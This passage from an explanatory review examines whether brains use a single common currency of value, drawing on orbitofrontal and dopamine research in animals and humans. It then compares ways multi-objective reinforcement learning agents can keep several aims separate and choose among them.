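These results are the strongest evidence for the common currency hypothesis. The range effect depends on a graded signal for each juice, so it is hard to explain if the OFC only registers which juice the monkey is leaning towards. But the monkeys were trading one drink against another, which is very different from trading food against safety or company.

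Experiments that switch the region off have given conflicting results. Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, offered mice water or sugar water. An odour identified each drink, and the odour's concentration indicated the amount. The researchers used light to silence the lateral orbital area, which appears to correspond to the part of the OFC studied in monkeys. In all seven mice, the exchange rates varied erratically from session to session and choices became less consistent. Most of the mice relied more on habits, such as favouring one side. The light had no effect on three control mice whose neurons lacked the light-sensitive protein.

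By contrast, Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018) found in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* that silencing the medial OFC did not change how six rats chose between flavoured food pellets on touchscreens. The average exchange rate was 1.65 with or without silencing, and the experiment could have detected a change of about a tenth. The rats were equally consistent, and their exchange rates still multiplied as they should. (If one A is worth two B and one B is worth three C, one A should be worth six C.) The silencing did work, because rats from the same group gave up sooner in a separate task where each pellet required more lever presses than the last. The same researchers had earlier silenced the lateral OFC, also without affecting choice, although the rats stopped adjusting their behaviour when a food lost its value.

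Differences in method may explain part of the conflict. Kuwabara and colleagues silenced the OFC by exciting its inhibitory cells, which often shuts the area down more completely than inhibiting the output cells directly, as Gardner and colleagues did. Gardner and colleagues suggest instead that several circuits can support a well-practised choice, and that the OFC matters more when options are new or changing. Other work in rats suggests that OFC value signals are used for learning, not choice. Kuwabara and colleagues object that several of the rodent studies cited against a role for the OFC in choice didn't require animals to trade one feature of a reward against another, but this objection doesn't apply to the pellet task. Lesion results give some support to the several-circuits explanation. After damage to the central OFC, monkeys keep their basic food preferences but adjust poorly when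 they have eaten their fill of one food.

### Value in human scans

Brain-imaging studies cover a much wider range of goods. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (Sripada, 2026) cites evidence that activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the ventral striatum, a region deeper in the brain, rises with the expected value of what people are offered. This holds for food, money, attractive faces, consumer goods and moral outcomes, and the activity predicts the rates at which people exchange some of these goods for others. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai list further studies of trade-offs, including one in which people weighed the number of lives at risk against the chance of saving them.

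However, overlapping activity is weak evidence for a shared code. Each point in a scan averages over many neurons, so food and money could engage different cells in the same spot. For a stricter test, researchers train a decoder to read value from the pattern of activity for one kind of good, then test it on another. Human studies have decoded value across categories of goods and across senses, with controls for salience, the degree to which something grabs attention. A disgusting food helps separate value from salience because it grabs attention but has low value.

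Such a decoder, like a successful probe, doesn't show that the person's choice depended on the pattern. It is also unclear how well the human and monkey findings match. Value signals in human scans often lie closer to the midline than the cells recorded in monkeys, and Padoa-Schioppa and Cai could not say why. *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* suggests that the OFC represents value on a continuous scale, while the ventromedial prefrontal cortex takes part in the choice.

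### The case against value signals

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, accept that the brain can work out values when it needs to, but doubt that it does so by default. They define value as the worth of a single item, on a scale that covers every kind of good and doesn't change with the alternatives. Experimenters estimate this worth from choices, so anything that influences choice, including attention, arousal and the vigour of a movement, will correlate with the estimate.

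A neuron's activity might also just identify an option. Hayden and Niv discuss an experiment in which a decoder could determine from OFC activity which of four amounts of juice a picture signaled. The cells might have encoded four amounts on a scale, or just four labels. To tell these apart, Hayden and Niv propose showing a monkey two pictures that each signal 0.05 ml. If the cells encode value, the pair should produce the same activity as one picture that signals 0.10 ml, even though the monkey has never seen the pair. In 2021 they knew of nobody who had tried this.

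The test works even if a monkey values the second drop less than the first, because both offers deliver the same amount. But a code for volume would also pass, so using different juices would make the test stronger. For the monkey with a rate of three to one, a bundle of one grape and three apple should match six apple. *Studying neural responses for multi-component economic choices in human and non-human primates* comes close to this test. It describes monkeys choosing between bundles of two rewards. OFC responses followed the monkeys' indifference curves, which connect bundles they like equally, and ten neurons were enough to predict choices with 80% accuracy. When a monkey was sated on one reward, both its preferences and the responses shifted. Fixed labels would not shift this way, but these results don't replace a test with unfamiliar combinations.

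Another objection is that OFC responses are often relative. In a 1999 experiment, neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better, and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. Hayden and Niv think this looks like a record of preference, which the brain could produce only after comparing the options. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai attribute the difference to range adaptation, and cite cells whose response to one juice stayed the same regardless of the alternative.

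Range adaptation, however, means that the same firing rate can represent different values in different cells. In the earlier example, 15 spikes a second meant 4.5 units of value from a grape cell but 1.5 from an apple cell, so a circuit that compared raw firing rates would treat unequal offers as equal. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* reports that monkeys' preferences do not change when the range of offers does, so the decision circuit must correct for adaptation somewhere. Raw firing rates are therefore not a common scale of value, and if the cortex has one, it exists only after this correction.

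The cells are also less specialized than their names suggest. In *The Laminar Organization of a Decision Circuit in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, Livi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that about half of the neurons they analysed in mice encoded two or more variables, such as the value of an offer and the side the mouse chose, when the analysis allowed for neurons that encode several. This makes it harder to show that a given cell contributes to a choice because it encodes value. It doesn't rule out a value signal, since a population of neurons can carry a quantity that no single cell encodes on its own.

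Hayden and Niv also argue that animals can choose well without overall values. One way is the *priority heuristic*, a lexicographic rule with a threshold. Someone choosing between two flats takes the cheaper one if the rents differ enough, and otherwise compares the next most important feature, such as size. Honeybees use another method to choose among nest sites, which differ on roughly 20 features. Each scout makes a rough check of only three or four features before signalling how good the site seems, and the swarm settles on a site as scouts attract others to it. A researcher who recorded the scouts' signals would find that they correlated with each site's overall quality, even though no bee had computed it.

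Sripada concedes that a person who uses a heuristic doesn't choose between the options directly by their value, but argues that value determines which heuristic the person uses. People tend to rely on one or two features when those are enough to find the best option, and to weigh many when they are not. In a model by Lieder and Griffiths, people learn how well each strategy works for each kind of problem, taking into account how long it takes. The model predicted people's choice of strategy better than three simpler models did.

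Sripada calls this a *meta-level* currency, as opposed to an *options-level* one, and applies it to conflicts between systems in the brain. Suppose one system estimates that option A is worth 12 and B is worth 4, while a habit favours B without assigning it a value. The brain can't put these two outputs on one scale, but it could still compare how well each system usually does. If planning brings an average of 10 units of reward and takes time and effort equivalent to 3 units, while habit brings 8 and takes the equivalent of 0.5, following the habit is the better policy. In experiments by Kool, Gershman and Cushman, people planned more when accuracy earned more, but only in tasks where planning improved accuracy. A fixed rule of planning more whenever the stakes rise would not produce this pattern. But a person who chose this way would have a single scale for comparing systems and might still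 have none for comparing A and B.

### Learning what to do without learning what it is worth

The sharpest disagreement is about *policy-gradient* methods, reinforcement learning algorithms that adjust the agent's policy directly instead of estimating the value of each action. Some neuroscientists think the brain uses a related method called *actor-critic* learning. The actor stores how strongly the agent tends to take each action, and the critic predicts how much reward the situation will bring on average. The agent becomes more likely to repeat an action when the reward exceeds the prediction, and less likely when it falls short.

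Hayden and Niv imagine four actions that yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. If an animal at first tries them equally often, the critic comes to expect 2.25 drops. The prediction errors are then −1.25, −0.25, 0.75 and 0.75, so the animal drifts towards the last two actions. Chance favours one of these, and the animal may end up with tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It behaves perfectly, but its tendencies don't show that the second action was better than the first or that the fourth was as good as the third. Nor does the critic's prediction, because it covers the situation as a whole.

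In support, Hayden and Niv cite an experiment in which people learned about one pair of options that brought rewards and another that brought punishments. If the rewarding options win a point 75% and 25% of the time, and the punishing ones lose a point 25% and 75% of the time, then the worse rewarding option is worth 0.25 and the better punishing option −0.25. Yet when the experimenters later offered these two options together, people tended to pick the punishing one. They had learned to choose it within its own pair, as a policy learner would. But people who learned values relative to each pair's average would make the same choice. The averages are 0.5 and −0.5, so the relative value is −0.25 for the rewarding option and 0.25 for the punishing one. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a fixed scale for all goods than against value in general.

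Sripada replies that policy learners still need a currency while they learn. If an action brings juice worth 3 and a fright worth −2, the learner must add these to get 1 before it can adjust its tendency to repeat the action. Sripada calls this a *learning-phase* currency, as distinct from a *decision-phase* currency, which the agent uses when it chooses. This is right, and Hayden and Niv largely grant it when they note that reinforcement learning models require rewards that can be added together. But their claim is about the decision variable, so a common currency in the training signal doesn't refute it. An animal whose tendencies to take four actions are 0, 0, 1 and 0 has no scale on which to compare those actions when it acts.

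Sripada also argues that a learned policy conveys information about value because it identifies the action with the highest expected value. This conflicts with Sripada's own definition, under which a common currency must represent how good the options are or how much they differ, not just their order. Sripada's claim that all reinforcement learning algorithms use a common currency is also too broad, since multi-objective algorithms can learn from several rewards without adding them up. Whether brains add rewards up depends partly on whether all dopamine neurons signal the same prediction error.

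### When the exchange rate moves

Walasek and Brown object to a common currency because it would require a fixed exchange rate between an option's attributes, whereas people's rates shift with context. Suppose an employer choosing between Ana, who has the better personality, and Ben, who works harder, picks each half the time. Then Sam, who closely resembles Ana, applies. In experiments of this kind, the new option takes most of its share from the one it resembles, so the employer might now pick Ben 50% of the time and Ana and Sam 25% each. Ben is now twice as likely as Ana to get the job, though neither has changed. Walasek and Brown conclude that no fixed utility function can easily accommodate such shifts.

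Sripada agrees that they are a problem for expected utility theory, which describes preferences, but not for a theory of the mechanism that produces those preferences. In *multi-attribute decision field theory*, a person attends to one attribute at a time, compares the options on it, and adds the differences to a running total for each option. The person chooses the first option whose total reaches a threshold. When the employer thinks about work ethic, Ben gains on both rivals. When the employer thinks about personality, Ana and Sam both gain, and random variation determines which of them gets further ahead. Ben therefore keeps his share of the choices, while Ana and Sam divide the rest.

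The running totals put every candidate on one scale, so this model does have a scalar decision variable. But it has no stable exchange rate, because Ana's total depends on who else applied. Sripada's answer therefore succeeds only if we accept a weaker kind of currency than the one in the juice experiments. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai stress that the OFC's response to one juice does not depend on the other juice on offer, and they suggest that this is why monkeys' choices are usually transitive. A brain might have both, with stable values for familiar drinks and totals worked out on the spot for job applicants. The model also assumes that an advantage in personality can offset a disadvantage in work ethic. If the employer could find no rate at which to trade one for the other, which decision theorists call a preferential gap, adding the differences would misdescribe the choice.

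### Can the hypothesis fail?

With these refinements, a common currency can operate when an agent learns or when it decides, and it can rank options or systems. This invites the complaint that no result could count against the hypothesis. Sripada answers that each version rests on a specific mechanism, and that experiments can test each one:

| Where the single scale operates | What would count against it |
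|---|---|
| Comparing options at the moment of choice | Bundles that an animal likes equally produce unequal value signals, or choices follow feature-by-feature rules |
| Learning from rewards | Each kind of reward has its own prediction error, and the errors never combine |
| Choosing between systems or strategies | People switch strategies on fixed cues even when switching doesn't pay |

Each version of the hypothesis can be tested separately, and evidence for one does little to support the others. The general hypothesis is much harder to refute. Sripada says it would be refuted if evidence overturned all or most of the mechanisms it relies on. An animal that chose by habit would still count in its favour if it had learned the habit from a single reward signal. By that standard, any program trained by policy gradients on one reward has a common currency, even if it computes nothing about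 the value of its options when it acts.

The claim that the cortex uses a single scale at the moment of choice is the version most easily proved wrong, and Hayden and Niv dispute it. Stimulation experiments support it for monkeys choosing between juices, but rats can trade one food against another at a steady rate with part of their orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) switched off. To defend a single scale in those rats, a neuroscientist would have to find it elsewhere in the brain and show that disturbing it changes what they choose.

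## Whether dopamine teaches with one signal or many

An animal has to learn where to find food, water and company. Much of that learning depends on dopamine, a chemical that small groups of neurons in the midbrain release into other parts of the brain. The standard theory treats dopamine as a training signal that carries one number, the error in the animal's prediction of reward, so the brain must combine different kinds of reward before it learns from them. More recent work suggests that different dopamine neurons carry different errors. If so, a brain could learn about each aim separately, even if it compares options on one scale when it chooses.

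### One error for every reward

The theory borrows from *temporal-difference learning*, an algorithm that corrects each value estimate by comparing it with the next one. When an animal moves from state s to state s′, the prediction error is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward in s, γ is the discount factor and V is the animal's current estimate of each state's value. The animal then adds a fraction of δ to V(s).

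Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable times, and juice worth 10 follows one step later. Before any learning, every estimate is 0, so the juice produces an error of 10. With γ = 0.9, the estimates settle at 10 for the moment of the juice and 9 for the light. The juice then produces an error of 10 − 10 = 0. Because nothing predicts the light, it produces an error of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. If the juice doesn't arrive, the error is −10.

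Dopamine neurons in trained animals behave much like this. They respond strongly to unexpected rewards, less to expected ones, and also to cues that predict reward. Their firing drops when an expected reward doesn't come. Campbell, Ra and colleagues traced part of the calculation to a circuit in mice in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (2025). They used light to activate neurons in the ventral striatum, a major target of dopamine. Steady activation produced a burst of dopamine at the start, a dip at the end and mild suppression in between. The equation predicts even the suppression, because when the value stays at V, the error is γV − V, which is negative. But a brain could run this calculation once for all rewards or separately for each.

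*Dopamine prediction error responses integrate subjective value from different reward dimensions* (Lak, Stauffer and Schultz, 2014) tested whether the error combines different rewards. Two monkeys chose between cues that predicted different juices and different gambles. The researchers put the cues on a shared scale by working out how much blackcurrant juice each monkey considered as good as each cue, then recorded dopamine neurons while the cues appeared one at a time. One monkey preferred one of the juices but didn't care about risk, and its neurons distinguished the juices but not the risks. The other monkey also liked to gamble, and its neurons distinguished both. In a further test with that monkey, cues predicted either juice or a mash of banana, chocolate and hazelnut, and 15 of 20 neurons tracked value on the shared scale.

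The dopamine signal also follows momentary changes in how much a monkey wants a reward. Hill, Hickman and colleagues (2024), in *Dopamine neurons encode trial-by-trial subjective reward value in an auction-like task*, trained monkeys to bid for juice. The monkeys' bids for the same amount of juice varied from trial to trial, and their dopamine responses varied with the bids.

These results show that dopamine errors depend on subjective value, but a neuron can track value and still respond more strongly to one kind of reward than to another of equal value. For example, one neuron might add three spikes per unit of juice value and one per unit of food value, while another does the reverse. Both fire more as the value of either reward rises. Together they add four spikes per unit of value for either reward, so their total is a scalar error. The difference between them identifies the type of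 reward.

### A separate value for each need

A single error has a practical drawback, because it trains estimates that reflect the animal's needs at the time of learning. Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, propose that the brain instead learns a value for each type of reward and combines them only when it needs a total. Each type i, such as food or water, has its own prediction error:

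δᵢ = rᵢ + γVᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s)

The animal uses this error to update Vᵢ alone. To judge a state, it weights each value by its current need mᵢ and adds the results:

V(s) = m₁V₁(s) + m₂V₂(s) + …

A rat has learned that one path leads to an orchard and another to a stream, which have the food and water values below. When the rat is hungry, its weights are 1 for food and 0.2 for water. When it is thirsty, they are 0.2 for food and 1 for water.

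| Path | Food value | Water value | Total when hungry | Total when thirsty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard | 6 | 1 | 6.2 | 2.2 |
| Stream | 2 | 4 | 2.8 | 4.4 |

The rat switches to the stream as soon as it becomes thirsty. A rat that learned only totals while hungry would start with estimates of 6.2 for the orchard and 2.8 for the stream. If each trip corrected a fifth of the error, it would go to the orchard nine more times before its estimate for the orchard fell below 2.8.

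Separate errors also let a learner correct mistakes that would cancel in a total. Suppose the orchard has one unit less food than the rat expected and one unit more water, so the errors are −1 and +1. If the rat needs both equally, the errors cancel and a scalar learner changes nothing, even though both expectations were wrong. But as long as needs stay fixed, both kinds of learner eventually reach the same totals, as with any weighted sum of rewards.

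Millidge and colleagues apply the Reward Bases model to an experiment on rats. The apparatus extended one lever before squirting sugar water into a rat's mouth and another before very salty water, which rats dislike. Researchers then injected the rats with drugs that mimic severe salt deprivation, a state the rats had never experienced. The rats immediately approached the salt lever. Ordinary temporal-difference learning predicts that they would avoid it until they had tasted the salt again and found it rewarding. In Reward Bases, the rats already have an estimate of how much salt the lever predicts, and only the weight on that estimate changes, for example from −1 to 1.

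This explanation assumes that rats keep track of salt even when they have no use for it. Other explanations are also possible. A rat could plan, by remembering that the lever leads to salt and working out that salt is now good. Or it could learn a *successor representation*, which stores how often each state leads to every other state and can assign new values to all of them at once. In a simulated room of 36 squares with three objects, Millidge and colleagues found that the successor representation performed about as well as Reward Bases, but stored 1,296 numbers rather than 108. They add that planning probably relies on the cortex, yet fruit flies, which have no cortex, also adjust their behaviour to their needs. These points suggest that the simpler mechanism is plausible, but the salt experiment can't show that rats use it.

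Dopamine responses change with need. In another rat experiment, researchers let the animals eat or drink their fill of one reward. On the first trial afterwards, the lever for that reward produced a smaller dopamine response than the lever for the other. To match this, Millidge and colleagues multiply each error by the current need, which also makes animals learn faster about things they lack. This change makes the salt result harder to explain, because a rat with no need for salt would learn nothing about the salt lever and so would have no estimate to use when it became deprived.

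### Nineteen neurons from one monkey

Reward Bases predicts that some dopamine neurons respond more to one type of reward than to others. Millidge and colleagues tested this by reanalysing 19 neurons from the juice and food recordings by Lak and colleagues, the only suitable published dataset they knew of.

If all the neurons carried the same error, those that responded strongly to the best food cue should also have responded strongly to the best juice cue. The correlation between the two responses was slightly negative, and lower than in any of 1,000 random reshufflings of the trials. Two neurons fired well below their usual rate at the best food cue, although it predicted the monkey's second-favourite reward. In 7 of the 19 neurons, the effect of value depended on the type of reward, where chance alone would produce about one. The neurons' preferences were similar in the first and second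 halves of the trials, so passing changes in the monkey's appetite probably don't explain these differences.

Few of the neurons specialized completely, and most responded to both rewards in different proportions, like the pair that added three spikes for one reward and one for the other. This explains how the same recordings could support both a shared scale and separate rewards. But 19 neurons from one animal are very little evidence, and the monkey saw different pictures for food and juice, so the neurons could have been responding to the pictures. Millidge and colleagues tried a model in which each neuron responded to each picture in its own way, but it described the data less economically than one based on value and reward type.

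Experiments on mice provide broader support. *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states* reports that many dopamine neurons respond as water rehydrates a thirsty mouse, tens of minutes after it drinks, while different ones respond to nutrients in the gut. Mice learned to prefer one fluid to another only because it rehydrated them better, but not if the researchers silenced dopamine neurons after the mice drank. This shows that the learning needs dopamine. To show that the hydration neurons train a separate value for water, researchers would have to silence only those neurons and check that the mice could still learn about food. The separation is clearest in fruit flies. Millidge and colleagues describe how different dopamine neurons in the fly respond to sugar, water, courtship and unpleasant events, and mostly connect within their own compartments.

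### Whether the striatum can use a mixed signal

Dopamine spreads through the tissue around the fibres that release it, and one neuron's fibres can reach up to 5% of the striatum. Separate error signals might therefore mix too much to be useful individually. Wärnberg and Kumar (2023), in *Feasibility of dopamine as a vector-valued feedback signal in the basal ganglia*, tested this in a simulation. They trained a network that included a model striatum to reproduce a four-dimensional movement, with four dopamine neurons each carrying the error in one dimension. When every striatal cell received the same dopamine level, the network learned no better than one whose striatum didn't learn at all. When dopamine spread only a moderate distance, each cell received a different mixture of the four errors, and the network learned markedly better. Connections leaving the striatum adjusted to the mixtures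 during training, so no cell needed to receive a single error in isolation.

The advantage disappeared when dopamine spread so far that all cells received the same mixture, or when it lingered much longer than the movement took to change. Wärnberg and Kumar also assumed that dopamine neurons receive the four errors, which were errors of movement, not reward. Millidge and colleagues applied the same principle to food and juice. Their simulated dopamine neurons carried random mixtures of the two errors, yet the striatum's total output was close to the correct value of each cue when the simulated animal wanted its reward, and close to zero when it didn't.

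### Errors about flavours and other features

Dopamine neurons also respond to surprises that leave value unchanged. In *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors depend differently on the orbitofrontal cortex*, Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave rats chocolate or vanilla milk, which the rats liked equally. When the researchers swapped the flavours without changing the amounts, the error in value was zero, but dopamine neurons fired more, then settled down as the rats got used to the change. After damage to the hippocampus, the neurons didn't react to the swap. After damage to the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC), firing stayed high instead of settling. This suggests that the OFC helps to predict which reward is coming, separately from any role it has in choice.

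*Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors* (Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues, 2019) reports that the pattern across groups of neurons carries the content of the error, which suggests that the extra firing is more than general surprise. An *identity error* is not by itself evidence of separate aims, because a rat that predicts flavours separately may still care only about the total amount of milk. But the error would help a rat that grew tired of chocolate to revalue the well that supplies it.

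A different explanation of the variety among dopamine neurons needs only one reward. In the *feature-specific error model*, value is a sum of contributions from features of the situation, and each neuron reports the error for one feature:

δᵢ = r/N + γVᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s)

Here N is the number of features, and every neuron receives an equal share of the same reward r. Suppose the sight of towers contributes 3 to a mouse's expected reward and its position in a maze contributes 5. Seeing another tower raises the towers' contribution to 5 and leaves the position's unchanged. With γ = 1 and no reward at this step, the errors are 2 and 0. The neurons look specialized, but their errors add up to the ordinary scalar error of 2.

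The model fits recordings from mice that ran through a virtual maze and earned water by turning towards the side with more towers. During the run, different dopamine neurons responded to different things, including position, viewing angle and towers on one side, but their responses were much more alike when the water arrived. Neurons that preferred towers on one side responded more strongly when that side already had more towers, so that another one made success more likely. This pattern is expected of a reward prediction error but not of a purely visual response. But the mice earned only water, so the recordings can't show whether food would have produced a different response.

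*Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* (Pan-Vazquez, Sanchez Araujo and colleagues, 2024) reports a related pattern in mice that turned a wheel in response to striped images. Dopamine fibres in one part of the striatum responded to images on the opposite side of the body before the mice had earned any reward. Mice with stronger responses later learned more about images on that side. Separate dopamine channels may help an animal learn about different parts of a scene, even when every part leads to the same sugar water reward.

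The feature-specific model could also explain the responses of the 19 monkey neurons. Millidge and colleagues analysed responses to the cues, and a picture that predicts food is a different feature from one that predicts juice, so different neurons could respond to them even if the monkey learned a single value. A better test would deliver food or juice without warning. Under the feature-specific model, neurons should respond to both according to their value, whereas under Reward Bases some should respond mainly to food and others mainly to juice.

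The brain can also learn about features without dopamine carrying information about them. In *Feature-specific prediction errors and surprise across macaque fronto-striatal circuits*, Oemisch, Westendorff and colleagues (2019) recorded neurons in the cortex and striatum that signalled errors only for a particular colour, location or direction of movement. These signals appeared, on average, about a tenth of a second later than error signals that didn't depend on any feature. The delay is consistent with local circuits receiving a general error signal and then linking it to the features of whatever the monkey had chosen.

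### Many numbers about one reward

A population of neurons can also carry several predictions about a single kind of reward. In *distributional reinforcement learning*, some neurons give more weight to good surprises and others to bad ones. If a cue brings 0 or 10 drops of juice equally often, a neuron that weights both kinds of surprise equally comes to predict 5 drops. A neuron that weights good surprises three times as heavily settles at 7.5, where its upward and downward adjustments balance (3 × 2.5 = 1 × 7.5), and one with the opposite bias settles at 2.5. If 6 drops then arrive, the neuron that predicts 7.5 fires less than usual and the one that predicts 2.5 fires more.

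Dabney and colleagues reported evidence for such a code in 2020. According to *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning*, dopamine neurons differed in the amount of reward at which their response changed from negative to positive, and in how strongly they weighted good and bad surprises. These two differences were correlated, and the researchers could reconstruct the range of possible rewards from the neurons' activity.

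Dopamine neurons may also differ in how steeply they discount future rewards. *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain* (Masset, Tano and colleagues, 2025) found such differences in mice. If two neurons have discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9 per second, and juice worth 10 will arrive in three seconds, their predictions are 1.25 and 7.29. A prediction of 1.25 on its own could mean a small reward soon or a large one later, but the two predictions together determine both the amount and the delay. *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons* (2025) extends the idea to a joint map of how much reward may come and when.

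None of these numbers distinguishes food from water. A rat with thousands of such neurons, all trained on one overall reward, would know a great deal about its chances of reward at the orchard but would still have to relearn the stream's value when it became thirsty. A brain could have one range of predictions for food and another for water, but evidence for a range of predictions doesn't show that the brain separates them by need.

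### From separate errors to a choice

Sripada's test for rejecting a common currency in learning requires separate errors that never combine, and the mammal recordings don't meet it. They give some reason to doubt that every dopamine neuron carries the same error, but most of the 19 monkey neurons mixed food and juice signals.

Even if the brain kept rewards completely separate during learning, it might still make choices by comparing single totals. Reward Bases keeps food and water separate in the training signal and the value estimates, then adds them, so the thirsty rat still compares 2.2 with 4.4. Separate errors also don't guarantee that choices will adapt when the animal's needs change. Millidge and colleagues describe an earlier model that also learns several values but weights the rewards by the animal's needs during learning. A rat that trained while hungry would store 6 for the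 orchard's food and 0.2 for its water, and the total would still be 6.2 after it became thirsty.

The same separate values could also feed a lexicographic rule, which never adds them. A thirsty rat might take whichever path has more water and consider food only to break ties. It would choose the stream, as would a rat using the weighted sum, and the two rats' errors while learning the paths could be identical.

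## How reinforcement learning agents keep several values apart

Engineers can build an agent that keeps its values separate, whereas neuroscientists have to infer whether a brain does. In *multi-objective reinforcement learning*, an agent receives a separate reward for each aim and learns a vector of values, one per aim. The rule it uses to choose actions also affects what it learns.

### Learning a list of values

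Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run reward from taking action a in state s. The vector version has the same form:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r and Q are lists with one entry per aim, s′ is the next state, and α is the fraction of the error that the agent corrects. The agent updates each entry separately, so each aim has its own prediction error, as in the Reward Bases model of dopamine. It is harder to define a′, the action the agent expects to take next. In ordinary Q-learning, a′ is the action with the highest Q, but when Q is a list, there may be no action with the highest value for every aim.

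Suppose the household robot cares only about speed and safety. From the next state it can rush, creep or compromise, and these options are worth (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) respectively. Moving to that state gives a reward of (−1, 0), and γ is 0.9. If the robot weights speed at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, it expects to rush, so it moves its estimate towards (−1 + 9, 0) = (8, 0). If it judges each option by its lower score, it expects to compromise, so it moves its estimate towards (−1 + 3.6, 3.6) = (2.6, 3.6). The same reward leads to different estimates because a value vector describes the results of behaving in a particular way.

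A network that serves many sets of weights on the aims needs those weights as an input. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a network with one output for each aim. Each output predicts an unweighted value, but the network still takes in the weights because they determine what the agent will do next.

An agent can also combine its aims when it updates its policy. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) computes a separate policy change for each aim. When two changes partly oppose each other, the method removes the conflicting part from the lower-priority one. If safety has priority with a change of (1, 0), and the change for speed is (−1, 1), the speed change becomes (0, 1), which no longer undoes the gain in safety.

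### Choosing among three policies

One policy *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every aim and better on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates form the *Pareto front*. Rushing, creeping and compromising are all on it. A policy worth (3, 4) would not be, because the compromise is faster and just as safe. The robot can therefore use the front to rule out policies, but not to choose among those that remain.

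No weighted sum of speed and safety ranks the compromise first. With a weight of w on speed and 1 − w on safety, rushing scores 10w, creeping scores 10(1 − w) and the compromise scores 4. One of the weights must be at least 0.5, so the better extreme always scores at least 5. On a graph of speed against safety, the compromise lies below the straight line between the extremes. Vamplew and colleagues note that no weighting favours a policy in such a concave part of the Pareto front. A compromise worth (6, 6) would lie above the line and would score highest under equal weights.

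This problem may also affect practical systems. In *Momba*, Štafa, Heiskanen and colleagues (2026) used weighted sums to train simulated robots to balance aims such as forward speed and energy use. For two of the robots, the range of tradeoffs had gaps, which the researchers attribute to the weighted sum.

Two other rules can select the compromise. The *worst-aim rule* scores each policy by its lowest entry. A *thresholded lexicographic rule* requires a minimum on one aim, then maximizes another among the policies that reach it. If the robot needs at least 3 for safety, rushing is ruled out, and the compromise is selected because it is faster than creeping. With a minimum of 5, only creeping qualifies, and with a minimum of 0, rushing is selected because it is the fastest.

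| Rule | Rush (10, 0) | Creep (0, 10) | Compromise (4, 4) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, 0.5 and 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | Rush or creep |
| Weighted sum, 0.7 and 0.3 | 7 | 3 | 4 | Rush |
| Worst aim | 0 | 0 | 4 | Compromise |
| Safety of at least 3, then speed | fails | 0 | 4 | Compromise |

Unlike the worst-aim rule, which still reduces each policy to one number, the threshold rule compares policies first on safety and then on speed.

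Vamplew and colleagues describe two further rules, which researchers have used to balance the interests of different people. The *generalised Gini* rule sorts a policy's scores from lowest to highest and gives the lowest score the greatest weight. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, each extreme scores 3 and the compromise scores 4. With weights of 0.55 and 0.45, each extreme scores 4.5, and the compromise still scores 4. *Nash welfare* multiplies the two scores and takes the square root, which gives 0 for each extreme and 4 for the compromise.

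One advantage of Nash welfare is that its ranking doesn't depend on units. Suppose the robot also has a plan worth (3, 9). The worst-aim rule ranks the compromise, worth (4, 4), above the new plan, by 4 to 3. If engineers measure speed in units a tenth as large, the compromise becomes (40, 4) and the new plan (30, 9), and the worst-aim rule ranks the new plan higher, by 9 to 4. Nash welfare ranks the new plan higher in both cases.

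### Averages and single runs

Suppose the robot flips a coin before each trip, then rushes on heads and creeps on tails. Its average is (5, 5), which beats the compromise on both aims, yet every trip scores zero on one of them. Whether the coin flip is an improvement depends on whether the owner applies the rule to the average or to each trip. Under the worst-aim rule, the results are:

| Policy | Lowest entry of the average | Average of each trip's lowest entry |
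|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 5 | 0 |
| Compromise | 4 | 4 |

The first column gives the *utility of expected returns* and the second the *expected utility of returns*. Hayes and colleagues illustrate the difference with a commuter. If the employer only cares whether the commuter is usually on time, early arrivals can make up for late ones, so the average matters. If each late arrival brings a fine, every journey matters. A patient who will have a treatment only once also cares about the single outcome. A weighted sum can't express this difference, since with equal weights the coin flip scores 5 either way.

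If only averages matter, the weighted sum's failure to find the compromise is less serious. Engineers can use weighted sums to find the two extremes, then have the robot mix them. Hayes and colleagues point out that such mixtures can match or beat every average on the front. The compromise is then no longer on the front, because a mixture that averages (5, 5) dominates it. But the robot has no reason to mix under any weights, because a coin flip never scores higher than the better of its two options.

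A threshold on the average is also easy to exploit. If the robot rushes on 70% of trips and creeps on the rest, it averages (7, 3). That meets the minimum of 3 for safety and is faster than the compromise, though most trips have no safety at all. Hayes and colleagues use a reservoir to show where random policies are unacceptable. Opening the gates and draining the water would be catastrophic for the town below, so a policy with some chance of doing this is unacceptable however good its other outcomes.

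Learning is harder when every run matters. Suppose the robot has already earned (6, 0) on a trip and can finish it in two ways, worth (4, 2) or (0, 5). Considered alone, the first finish is better because it scores 2 on its worst aim, while the second scores 0. But the totals for the whole trip would be (10, 2) and (6, 5), so the second finish is better. Ordinary Q-learning can take this into account only if the robot's state includes its running totals.

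### Learning many policies

Engineers often don't know in advance which tradeoff people will want, so they commonly guess a set of weights, train the agent, look at its behaviour and adjust the weights. Hayes and colleagues object that this explores only a few of the possible tradeoffs and leaves engineers to make decisions that belong to others. In their example, a clutch had to engage both quickly and smoothly. One group of researchers got acceptable results from a single scalar reward. A later study tried several scalarizations with different settings, and some of the resulting policies were better than the first group's.

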